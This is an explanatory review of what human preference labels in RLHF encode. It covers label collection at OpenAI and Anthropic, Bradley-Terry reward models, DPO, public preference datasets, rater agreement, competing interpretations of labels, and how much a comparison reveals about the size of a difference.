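# What Information Human Preference Labels Carry in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

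## How a preference label is collected and used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, but a likely continuation of a web page is often a poor reply to a request. Developers cannot define a good reply with a formula, so they show people two replies to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. Each recorded preference is called a preference label, and the person who gives it is called a rater, though many papers say annotator or labeller.

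Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to requests of almost every kind. Raters preferred the answers of the second paper's InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

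A preference label shows which of two answers the rater preferred. Researchers disagree about whether it also carries information about the strength of that preference, the rater's values, or the wishes of whoever wrote the rater's instructions. That depends first of all on what the developer saves when the rater clicks.

### From a click to a stored row

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes in detail how Anthropic collected preference labels for its early chat assistant. A crowdworker types a message, such as a request for help with a letter, and sees two answers, which may come from one model or from two. The crowdworker chooses the more helpful and honest answer and marks the choice on a scale from slight to strong preference. Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what counts as helpful. The conversation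 then continues from the chosen answer, and a typical conversation yields about four comparisons.

Anthropic also ran a second version of the task, in which raters tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and picked the more harmful answer in each pair. A rater's choice could therefore mean approval or disapproval, and no one can tell which without knowing the instructions.

Before training, Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons that raters had marked at the weakest setting and gave all the others equal weight, as plain wins. The training data therefore did not record whether a rater found one answer far better than the other or only somewhat better.

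OpenAI collected its InstructGPT labels differently. Most of the prompts came from customers, and contractors ranked four to nine answers to each one. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The contractors had to infer what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may sometimes have been wrong.

Whatever the interface, the training data usually end up as rows with three entries. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) writes such a row as $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other answer. The row doesn't identify the rater or give the reason for the choice. It usually also leaves out how firmly the rater chose, how long the decision took and which instructions applied. Anything that affects a label but is missing from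 the training record is called hidden context.

The word "chosen" can be misleading. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, points out that the chosen answer was only preferred to the alternatives shown with it, and all of the answers may be wrong.

### From rows to scores

To learn from these rows, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score $r$ and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend on the difference between the two scores:

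$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and to 90% when it is higher by 2.2. The gap in scores is the logarithm of the predicted odds. A 90% chance means odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2.

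Nobody observes the scores. Developers estimate them with a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible, which means making this loss small on average:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training widens the gap a little in the first case and narrows it by more in the second.

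Suppose that 100 raters compare the same two answers and 73 of them choose A. If the reward model scores A higher than B by 1, the average loss is 0.58. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 0.70 if the gap is 2.2, so an overconfident reward model does slightly worse than one that scores the answers equally. The loss is lowest when the gap reproduces the split among the raters. In practice, often only one rater labels a prompt, so the reward model has to estimate the split from labels on similar pairs.

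The estimates can be accurate. Bai and colleagues tested whether the gap between two answers' scores predicted how often raters chose the higher-scored one, using comparisons outside the training data. Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels came very close to the Bradley-Terry curve, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident. The test measured how often people chose an answer, so it doesn't establish whether the gap also measures how strongly any one person prefers it.

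### Why the scores have no zero point

Comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. Scores of 1 and 0 predict that raters will choose the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, and so do scores of 101 and 100, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant. Rafailov and colleagues show that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted choices or which model is best according to the scores. Developers therefore set the zero by convention. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by its raters averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the human-written summaries in their data.

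The convention is harmless in training, but it doesn't record how good the answers were, so a pair of excellent answers can produce the same row as a pair of useless ones.

Discarding votes that don't pick a winner can lose information, as votes on Chatbot Arena show. On this public website, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) followed votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend over 2024. Visitors had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better,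 so a developer who had kept only winners and losers could not have noticed the change.

### From scores to a trained model

In the reinforcement learning step the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (traditionally one called PPO) changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater takes part. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts without any labels for this step of InstructGPT. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty:

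$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this step began, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores become unreliable far from such text. Bai and colleagues saw significant failures when they optimised towards very high scores.

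Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, whose best solution has a known form, and solve it for the score. The score turns out to equal $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

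$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $s(y)$ is the part of the score that does not cancel.

Training on this loss makes the winning answer more probable relative to the losing one, with the largest changes on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler to run than the older method, but it uses the same three-entry rows and the same assumption about how people choose, so it can't get more information from a label.

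Human labels are now one of several training signals. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, that they are used where there is no right answer, such as when comparing two poems, while automatic checks reward correct mathematics and code that passes its tests. AI judges also supply some preference labels, and outsiders do not know the proportion of human to AI labels used to train the latest models.

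### Five datasets

Much of the research on what labels contain relies on a few public datasets, which differ a good deal in what they preserve. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's release of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to record disagreement between people from different countries. Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has a similar purpose and is much larger. *UltraFeedback* (2023) contains no human judgements, but developers use it in the same way as the others.

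| Dataset | Who rated | What the rater did | Rater identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 crowdworkers | Chose the more helpful, or the more harmful, of two answers | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 people, born in 75 countries | Scored up to four answers with a slider | Yes, with a personal profile |
| LMArena | Visitors to the website | Voted for A, B, a tie or "both are bad" | In some releases |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Chose the best of four answers | Yes |
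| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Scored four answers on four qualities | No human rater |

PRISM records the most information about each person. Participants first described their background and values in a survey, then talked to the models about subjects they chose. They rated answers by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software stored its position as a number from 1 to 100, which they could not see. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They preferred scores to choices because researchers can turn scores into a ranking but cannot recover scores from a ranking. They concede that two people may mean different things by the same score.

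Community Alignment includes written reasons for 44% of its comparisons. It also has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. HH-RLHF and PRISM have one rater per prompt, so of the three, only Community Alignment directly shows disagreement over the same prompt. Answers sampled independently tend to resemble one another, and raters cannot express a preference between values that none of the answers reflect. For the opening prompt of each conversation, Community Alignment therefore includes three model-written answers meant to represent different values, along with a fourth, ordinary one.

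LMArena's releases differ in whether they include the conversation text and an identifier for the voter. In 2023 LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, published 33,000 conversations with an anonymised user identifier. The 2024 log that Chen and colleagues analysed has an identifier derived from the voter's network address, but no text of prompts or answers. For a release of 140,000 conversations, LMArena (2025) lists the full text and a session identifier among the key fields, but no voter identifier. The 2023 release, though the smallest, is therefore the best of the three for linking what people read to the same voter across many sessions.

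UltraFeedback's scores cover instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers turn these scores into preference pairs by matching the highest-scored answer to a prompt with a lower-scored one picked at random, and the resulting rows look the same as human-labeled ones.

### How often raters agree

Two raters who see the same pair often choose differently. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group who produced no training data agreed 77.3%. In the earlier work on summaries, raters agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves 73%. Anthropic, which did not select its raters for agreement, found about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. LMSYS reported the highest of these rates in 2023,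 over 80%, among raters who were mostly graduate students with expertise in the topics of the questions.

Two raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 73% agreement is lower than it sounds. If every pair were equally hard, 73% agreement would mean that each rater had an 84% chance of choosing the more popular answer, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.65 between the two answers on the Bradley-Terry scale. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and a mixture of near-unanimous pairs and toss-ups can produce the same average.

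Recent agreement figures are no higher on tasks that are a matter of taste. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56.0% agreement on which of two arguments was more persuasive, barely above chance. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations and reached a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On pairs where one reply came from a clearly weaker model, kappa rose to 0.78. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of about 40,000 human comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports 0.89, but it uses a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale, so the figure can't be compared with the percentages. Agreement seems to depend more on how much the two answers differ, and on how far the question is a matter of taste, than on when the labels were collected.

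## Four views of what a preference label says

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether abortion is wrong. One answer sets out the main arguments on each side without taking a position. The other argues that abortion is not wrong and that the decision belongs to the pregnant woman. A rater prefers the balanced answer, and the developer saves the choice as a row of training data.

Researchers interpret a preference label in four main ways. It could be a noisy measurement of which answer is better, or one person's testimony, shaped by that person's values and experience. It could mainly reflect the instructions the rater was following. Or it could record an opinion the rater formed only when the question appeared. A researcher can hold one view about comparisons of code and another about comparisons of moral advice.

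### A noisy reading of one score

The idea that labels measure a hidden score has been part of RLHF from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. They treated the reward as a hidden quantity that explains people's choices, much as a chess player's Elo rating explains wins and losses. A rater sometimes picks the worse clip, just as a strong player sometimes loses to a weaker one, but the difference shows up over enough comparisons.

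Christiano and colleagues also allowed for plain mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters almost never choose wrongly when the gap in scores is large: at a gap of 5, they pick the worse clip less than 1% of the time. People press the wrong key more often than that. The 2017 system therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the gap:

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05$$

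The chance of choosing the better clip can no longer rise above 95%. If the gap is 5 and the rater picks the worse clip, the loss is 2.9 instead of 5.0, so training changes the reward model's scores much less in response to what was probably a slip.

The case for collecting more labels is that a majority of raters can be right more often than a single rater. Suppose the balanced answer about abortion really is better, and each rater notices this 73% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three raters will be right 82% of the time, and a majority of eleven will be right 95% of the time. But if raters share a bias toward long answers, their errors are not independent, and adding raters makes the developer more confident in the longer answer even when it is worse.

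Developers can also correct for errors if they know how common the errors are. If raters record the wrong answer 10% of the time and 73% of the labels favour A, then about 79% would have favoured A without the errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes such methods, which with enough data reach the same result as error-free labels would, but notes that the error rates are hard to estimate for reward models. It lists subjectivity and fatigue among the causes of error, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) includes disagreement between raters. On this view, if two people disagree about the abortion answers, at least one of their labels is a mistake.

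Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much a developer can gain from $M$ comparisons if every answer has a true score that nobody observes. A model that uses the comparisons to choose its answers can beat an uninformed model, on average, by at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the true scores, $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, and $K$ caps how far training may move the model from its starting point. The limit is the same whether raters always choose the better answer or make errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Aouad and colleagues also give a method for overcoming these errors, which compares every pair in a set of answers once, scores each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins, and picks the top scorer. As the set grows, the expected gap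 between the chosen answer's true score and the best answer's shrinks to zero.

The gain grows slowly, however. When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, a developer with 100 relevant comparisons would need about 100 million to double the gain. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The labels in that test came from a large reward model, so the test can't show whether human raters share a single score.

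*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, looks for a common standard in human votes. It uses 15 million preference pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counting the answer with more net upvotes as the preferred one. In a preliminary comparison of data sources, a model trained only on the mathematics board predicted Chatbot Arena visitors' choices with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on the whole site. Votes on the mathematics board apparently reflect something the general public also values.

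With more data, the WorldPM models got better at spotting flawed answers, and the largest model got better at recognising correct ones, but the models didn't get better at predicting subjective choices. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because some of the raters who labelled the test data like long, heavily formatted answers. They recommend minimising the influence of a few people's subjective judgement. But after adjusting for length and formatting, they still found no improvement on subjective choices with more data, and they leave the reason open. One would also expect this result if subjective questions had no single score to find.

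### Testimony from a particular person

A score that describes only the answer leaves out who chose it and why. A rater who opposes abortion may prefer the balanced answer because the other one argues for a conclusion they reject. A rater who supports abortion rights may also prefer it, because they don't think a chatbot should try to persuade anyone. A third rater may find the balanced answer cowardly. Researchers who treat labels as testimony think a developer should want to know these reasons.

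In mathematical terms, the score now depends on the rater $u$ as well as on the prompt and the answer:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,u) - r(x,B,u)\big)$$

When labelers disagree, more labels bring the developer closer to the average choice, which may be nobody's view. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. The average is 50%, so a reward model that can't tell the groups apart would score the two options equally, as if everyone were indifferent. Wu and Bodhwani survey 70 works on what they call pluralistic alignment, which treats disagreement as part of what a model should learn. They add that a developer has to decide whose preferences count before anyone can judge whether the model has learned them.

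*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), which predates chat assistants, criticises the assumption that every item has one true label. Projects that make this assumption write strict guidelines to prevent disagreement, or settle disagreements by majority vote, so they never find out which items people understand in several ways. Under the alternative, which researchers now call perspectivism, variation between raters is "intrinsically meaningful" and not purely an error to remove (*Whose Values?*, 2025).

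Perspectivists can accept that some disagreement is noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) similarly separates disagreement that a better design would resolve from disagreement that follows the raters' identities. Clarifying the guidelines and seeing whether the disagreement goes away is therefore a possible test, but not a decisive one, because a guideline that tells raters to prefer balanced answers would also make their labels on abortion questions agree without changing their views on abortion.

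Testimony can reflect a rater's skill as well as their values. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, and they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) describes the hidden reward function as the rater's tacit understanding of the task, although the study used simulated raters.

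Differences in raters' skill and differences in their values call for different treatment. Obstetricians judging whether an answer about abortion misstates a medical risk should mostly agree, and averaging their labels will remove occasional mistakes. But if raters disagree about the moral status of a fetus, averaging removes the disagreement that a perspectivist wants to keep. Someone can therefore believe that labels contain expertise and also believe in a single score, at least for questions that expertise can settle.

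### The wishes of whoever wrote the instructions

Most raters are paid, and they try to rate as their employer asks. If the guidelines require them to prefer balanced answers on contested moral questions, a careful rater will choose the balanced answer about abortion whatever their own view. A researcher can then learn more from the label about the author of the guidelines than about the rater.

In a 2022 discussion of whose preferences InstructGPT had learned, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and through them to OpenAI. They had written the instructions, and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They had also chosen the roughly 40 contractors partly by how often each applicant agreed with the researchers' labels. The model hedged too much, and they suspected this was partly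 because their instructions told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

That much-quoted sentence is one item in a list that also includes the raters, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the customers whose prompts were used. The customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI's employees, so they were hardly typical either. Ouyang and colleagues say that raters' beliefs and cultural backgrounds may affect some of the labels, and they ask for more research on how much instructions matter. In their view, the labels mix the wishes of several people, including the researchers.

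A month later, Anthropic explained why it had let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Bai and colleagues wanted to test training techniques and did not want to define the terms. They picked workers by the quality of their writing and hoped that varied data and "the wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked labels.

Bai and colleagues found that about 20 workers had produced some 80% of their data. Anthropic told these workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward honest answers. But they were still supposed to choose the answer that they themselves found more helpful and honest, whereas an OpenAI rater who chose the balanced answer about abortion was supposed to choose as OpenAI's researchers would have.

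### Possibly no preference at all

The views so far assume that the rater has a preference, even if the instructions override it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position*. They argue that standard RLHF depends on three assumptions: people have preferences about the answers, the task captures those preferences, and combining the labels recovers the truth when people disagree. Researchers on pluralistic alignment have mostly challenged the third. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two, which they consider more basic because neither averaging labels nor preserving disagreement helps if there was no preference.

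Their argument draws on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other answers express constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations are on their minds. A rater who has just read about biased chatbots might see the balanced answer about abortion as fair, but see it as evasive on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar case in the PRISM data, where one person rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

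Raters may also answer different questions without realising it. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and another practical. Asking the same question again won't reveal the problem, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting will give consistent labels. In the training data, this misunderstanding looks just like a disagreement about values. Rewriting the question would be a better response than building a separate model for each group of raters.

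Those who treat labels as noisy measurements can reasonably reply that a rater who would choose the balanced answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, which the Bradley-Terry model is designed to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. But a rater with no preference could produce the same 75% by usually picking the answer on the left, if the balanced answer appears there often enough. Randomizing the order would fix this. It wouldn't help if raters were responding to surface features of the text, because the reward model would learn to respond to those features too, and more labels wouldn't correct it.

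Ghafouri and colleagues expect most people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. They worry mainly about unfamiliar questions and questions of value. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and train on genuine preferences with the disagreements intact. They leave open whether this filtering produces better reward models.

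### What developers want the labels for

Even if everyone agreed about what the abortion label contains, a developer would still have to decide whether to act on it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that there are three possible reasons to do so, and that researchers seldom say in their RLHF papers which one they rely on.

Coyne calls the first reason "extension." Raters judge cases the developer has no time to judge, and they try to choose as the developer would. The developer is free to change any label they disagree with. When labels serve as evidence, raters know something the developer doesn't, so ignoring them would be irrational. Raters may know a fact, such as whether an answer describes a medical procedure correctly, or they may show what their community believes.

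Labels have authority, in Coyne's sense, when the raters are entitled to decide. This entitlement depends on who the raters are and requires no special knowledge. A single crowdworker lacks it, but Coyne thinks a random or representative group could have it, provided the developer has agreed to hand over the decision. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". If the group decides that the assistant should take a side on abortion, the developer has a reason to comply even if it believes the decision is wrong.

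Each role affects how a developer should collect labels. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the abortion example, with separate rows for the two kinds of evidence.

| Role of the labels | Choosing raters | Wording the question | Checking quality | Pooling answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | "Which answer best fits company policy?" | Compare with the developer's own labels, or measure agreement between raters | Pick one winner and treat dissent as noise |
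| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, which answer is more accurate?" | Measure agreement between raters | Picking one winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Which answer would most people here find fairer?" | Use neither the developer's labels nor agreement between raters | Keep the percentage who chose each answer |
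| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the assistant take a side on this question?" | Use neither the developer's labels nor agreement between raters | Start from majority rule, but consider whether it is fair to minorities |

The advice on checking quality goes against developers' common practice of treating agreement between raters as a sign of good data. Agreement is a good sign when there is a standard on which careful people should converge. But a representative sample of a divided country should disagree about abortion, and high agreement would suggest a problem with the sampling or the question.

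Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, citing OpenAI's statement about its researchers' preferences and its practice of marking down applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Coyne classifies Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence. That classification is less secure, because Bai and colleagues said they aimed to test a training method and never specified what the crowdworkers' choices were evidence of. Coyne's examples of authority include a 2022 method called jury learning, in which whoever deploys a model decides which groups of raters determine its output, and in what proportions.

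Coyne recommends different roles for different kinds of judgment. A developer may reasonably impose its own taste in matters of tone. Questions about medicine doses call for evidence about facts, and questions about offensive language for evidence about what a community accepts. For political controversies, Coyne favours authority, because reasonable people disagree and the decision affects all of them. An answer about abortion could involve all of these, since it may contain medical claims, adopt a tone and take a side. Coyne would collect separate labels for each aspect. This costs more, and Coyne leaves open how to weigh the labels when they conflict.

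### When the roles conflict

In Coyne's view, labels can't serve as both extension and authority, because a developer that picks raters who agree with it, and corrects them when they don't, removes the independence that would give their decisions authority. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since raters can't follow both the developer's opinion and the facts when the two differ. These two roles are compatible if the developer wants to follow the facts or the community, because it can then hire experts or take a poll and still get labels that extend its own wishes.

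Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because jurors are citizens chosen at random.

Coyne describes three ways a project can go wrong by mixing roles carelessly. One is self-defeat, in which parts of the process work against each other, as when a developer wants to know what the public thinks of its answers about abortion but dismisses raters who disagree with its staff. Coyne finds minor cases at both companies. OpenAI wanted raters who would follow its researchers, but it also tested applicants on identifying speech that was sensitive for different groups, which is a form of independent expertise. Anthropic wanted its workers' own judgement, but according to Coyne, its researchers discussed hard cases with them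 in a Slack channel. The Anthropic example looks weak, because Bai and colleagues say the channel was meant to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems.

Fragmentation happens when the instructions don't make the rater's role clear. OpenAI told its raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Given only that instruction, one rater might choose between the abortion answers by guessing the company's policy, another by following their conscience, and a third by imagining what their neighbours would accept. Nobody could later separate their labels by the role each had taken. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree, but doesn't test the idea. Close calls between similar answers would also lower agreement.

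Misattribution occurs when what a developer tells the public doesn't match what it did. A company might announce that ordinary people decided how its assistant discusses abortion, when its own staff selected those people and overruled them on difficult cases. Coyne considers this especially serious because the company would seem to share responsibility for the result while keeping nearly all the control.

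### Seven questions of fact

A developer can choose a role for its labels, but the labels may not be suited to it. Labels that mostly reflect the instructions would be poor evidence of what a community thinks. If the labels record non-attitudes, answers with no real opinion behind them, then annotators acting as a mini-legislature would have no preferences to enact. Whether labels can fill these roles depends on seven factual questions, and the four views lead to different expectations about the answers.

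- Do labels show how much better one answer is, or only which is better? If a single score lies behind all the choices, its size should show in how often people choose the winner. But 90 raters in 100 might choose the balanced answer while each of them only barely prefers it.
- Would the same rater choose the same answer next month, or if the two answers appeared in the other order? Averaging can deal with random changes of mind, but not with changes that all go in one direction.
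- Can researchers recover a rater's values from choices alone? Someone who prefers the balanced answer about abortion may respect both sides, or may simply like longer answers.
- Do labels contain skilled judgement that raters can't put into words? If they do, a reward model should learn distinctions that are missing from any written list of rules.
- How much does a rater's background affect the choice? If people from different countries or political parties choose alike once the task is clear, treating their remaining differences as noise will do little harm.
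- How much do the instructions affect the choice? The more labels change when a developer rewrites its guidelines, the less those labels reveal about the raters.
- How much of this survives training? With so much missing from the stored rows, a difference that is plain in the labels may leave no trace in the finished model.

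## How much a comparison reveals about the size of a difference

A preference label records one of two outcomes, so it can carry at most one bit of information. In practice it carries less, because raters disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, this would mean each rater picked the majority's answer with probability $q \approx 0.839$ (the solution of $q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$).

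Someone with no idea which answer the majority prefers starts with one bit of uncertainty. After seeing one label they still have a 16% chance of being wrong, which leaves 0.64 bits:

$$-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q) \approx 0.64$$

The label therefore supplies about 0.36 bits. At the 63% agreement Anthropic found between its researchers and its crowdworkers, the same calculation gives 0.20 bits. For the same agreement rate, the average label carries more information if pairs differ in difficulty. If raters were unanimous on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time, but the average label would carry 0.46 bits.

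A preference label carries almost no information about the size of the difference between two answers. Before the label arrives, either answer might be the better one, so a rater is as likely to choose A when the gap is large as when it is small. Xing (2026) measured this in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, using data from a perception experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference. Across 31,854 trials, a choice carried 0.33 bits about the signed difference (which bar was closer, and by how much) and 0.0001 bits about its size alone.

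Researchers call information about order "ordinal" and information about size "cardinal". Ordinal information is enough to pick the better of two answers, but not to make trade-offs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Everyone ranks the good outcome first, the mediocre one second and the catastrophe last, but this ranking doesn't settle which action to take. Training a language model involves similar trade-offs, because a change that improves some answers often makes others worse.

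### Reading size from frequency

A single label doesn't show how large a difference is, but many labels on the same pair might. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the estimated gap in scores under the Bradley-Terry model is about 1, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way. This method works only if raters make fewer mistakes as the gap grows.

Comparisons reveal little about the size of the gap between two answers' scores when nearly all raters agree. At a gap of 5, raters choose the better answer 99.3% of the time, so there is an even chance that 100 raters will all choose it. At a gap of 10, they almost certainly will. A developer therefore can't tell from a unanimous vote which of these gaps is the true one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that when a reward model learns from choices alone, its error grows exponentially with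 the size of the true scores. At a gap of 5, a label carries about one thirty-eighth as much information about the gap as it does when the answers' scores are equal.

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so a reward model has to learn from similar pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that this is enough to recover some information about the size of a difference. Suppose the data contain 100 different requests for a cover letter, each with one complete letter and one that still has "[company name]" in it. If raters prefer the complete letter in 95 of the 100 pairs, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores complete letters about 2.9 points higher, even though nobody rated the same pair twice. The scores also have to be consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

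Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. They ignored which item was ahead and measured the correlation between the true gap sizes and those learned by an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The correlation was clearly above zero in every setting, including one where the simulated raters never made a mistake. In that setting, how often raters prefer one item over another contains no information about the size of the gap, so the model must have got that information from the consistency of the scores and the similarity between items.

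This is evidence that ordinary training captures some information about the size of differences, though Kaufmann and colleagues describe that information as indirect and possibly weak. A reward model flexible enough to memorise each pair could push the gap between the two scores towards infinity in every pair, since each pair has only one label and that label always names an outright winner. And if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't determine how large an improvement to a poem is relative to an improvement to code.

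Simulations also can't show whether real people err less often when they care more. In the settings with noisy raters, Kaufmann and colleagues programmed the raters to err less often when the gap between the options was larger.

### The spelling mistake and the medical mistake

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use two pairs of answers to argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. The answers in the first pair are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly all raters will choose correctly in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model will assign about the same size to both improvements.

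An impossibility theorem shows that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the best available model. The proof uses two models that give different answers to just two prompts. Model A does better on a medical question, and model B does better on a question about style. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one thinks the medical question matters more and so prefers model A, while the other thinks style matters more and prefers model B. Both would produce the same labels, so a training method that uses only the labels must return the same model to both developers, and one of them will get the wrong model.

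More data won't help, because every additional label would also be the same for both developers. Counting wins can also mislead. Whitfill and Slocum describe a case in which correcting a medical error is worth 100 points and improvements on two other prompts are worth 0.2 points each. The model with the two small improvements wins on two of the three prompts but is far worse overall.

Trade-offs like this occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began.

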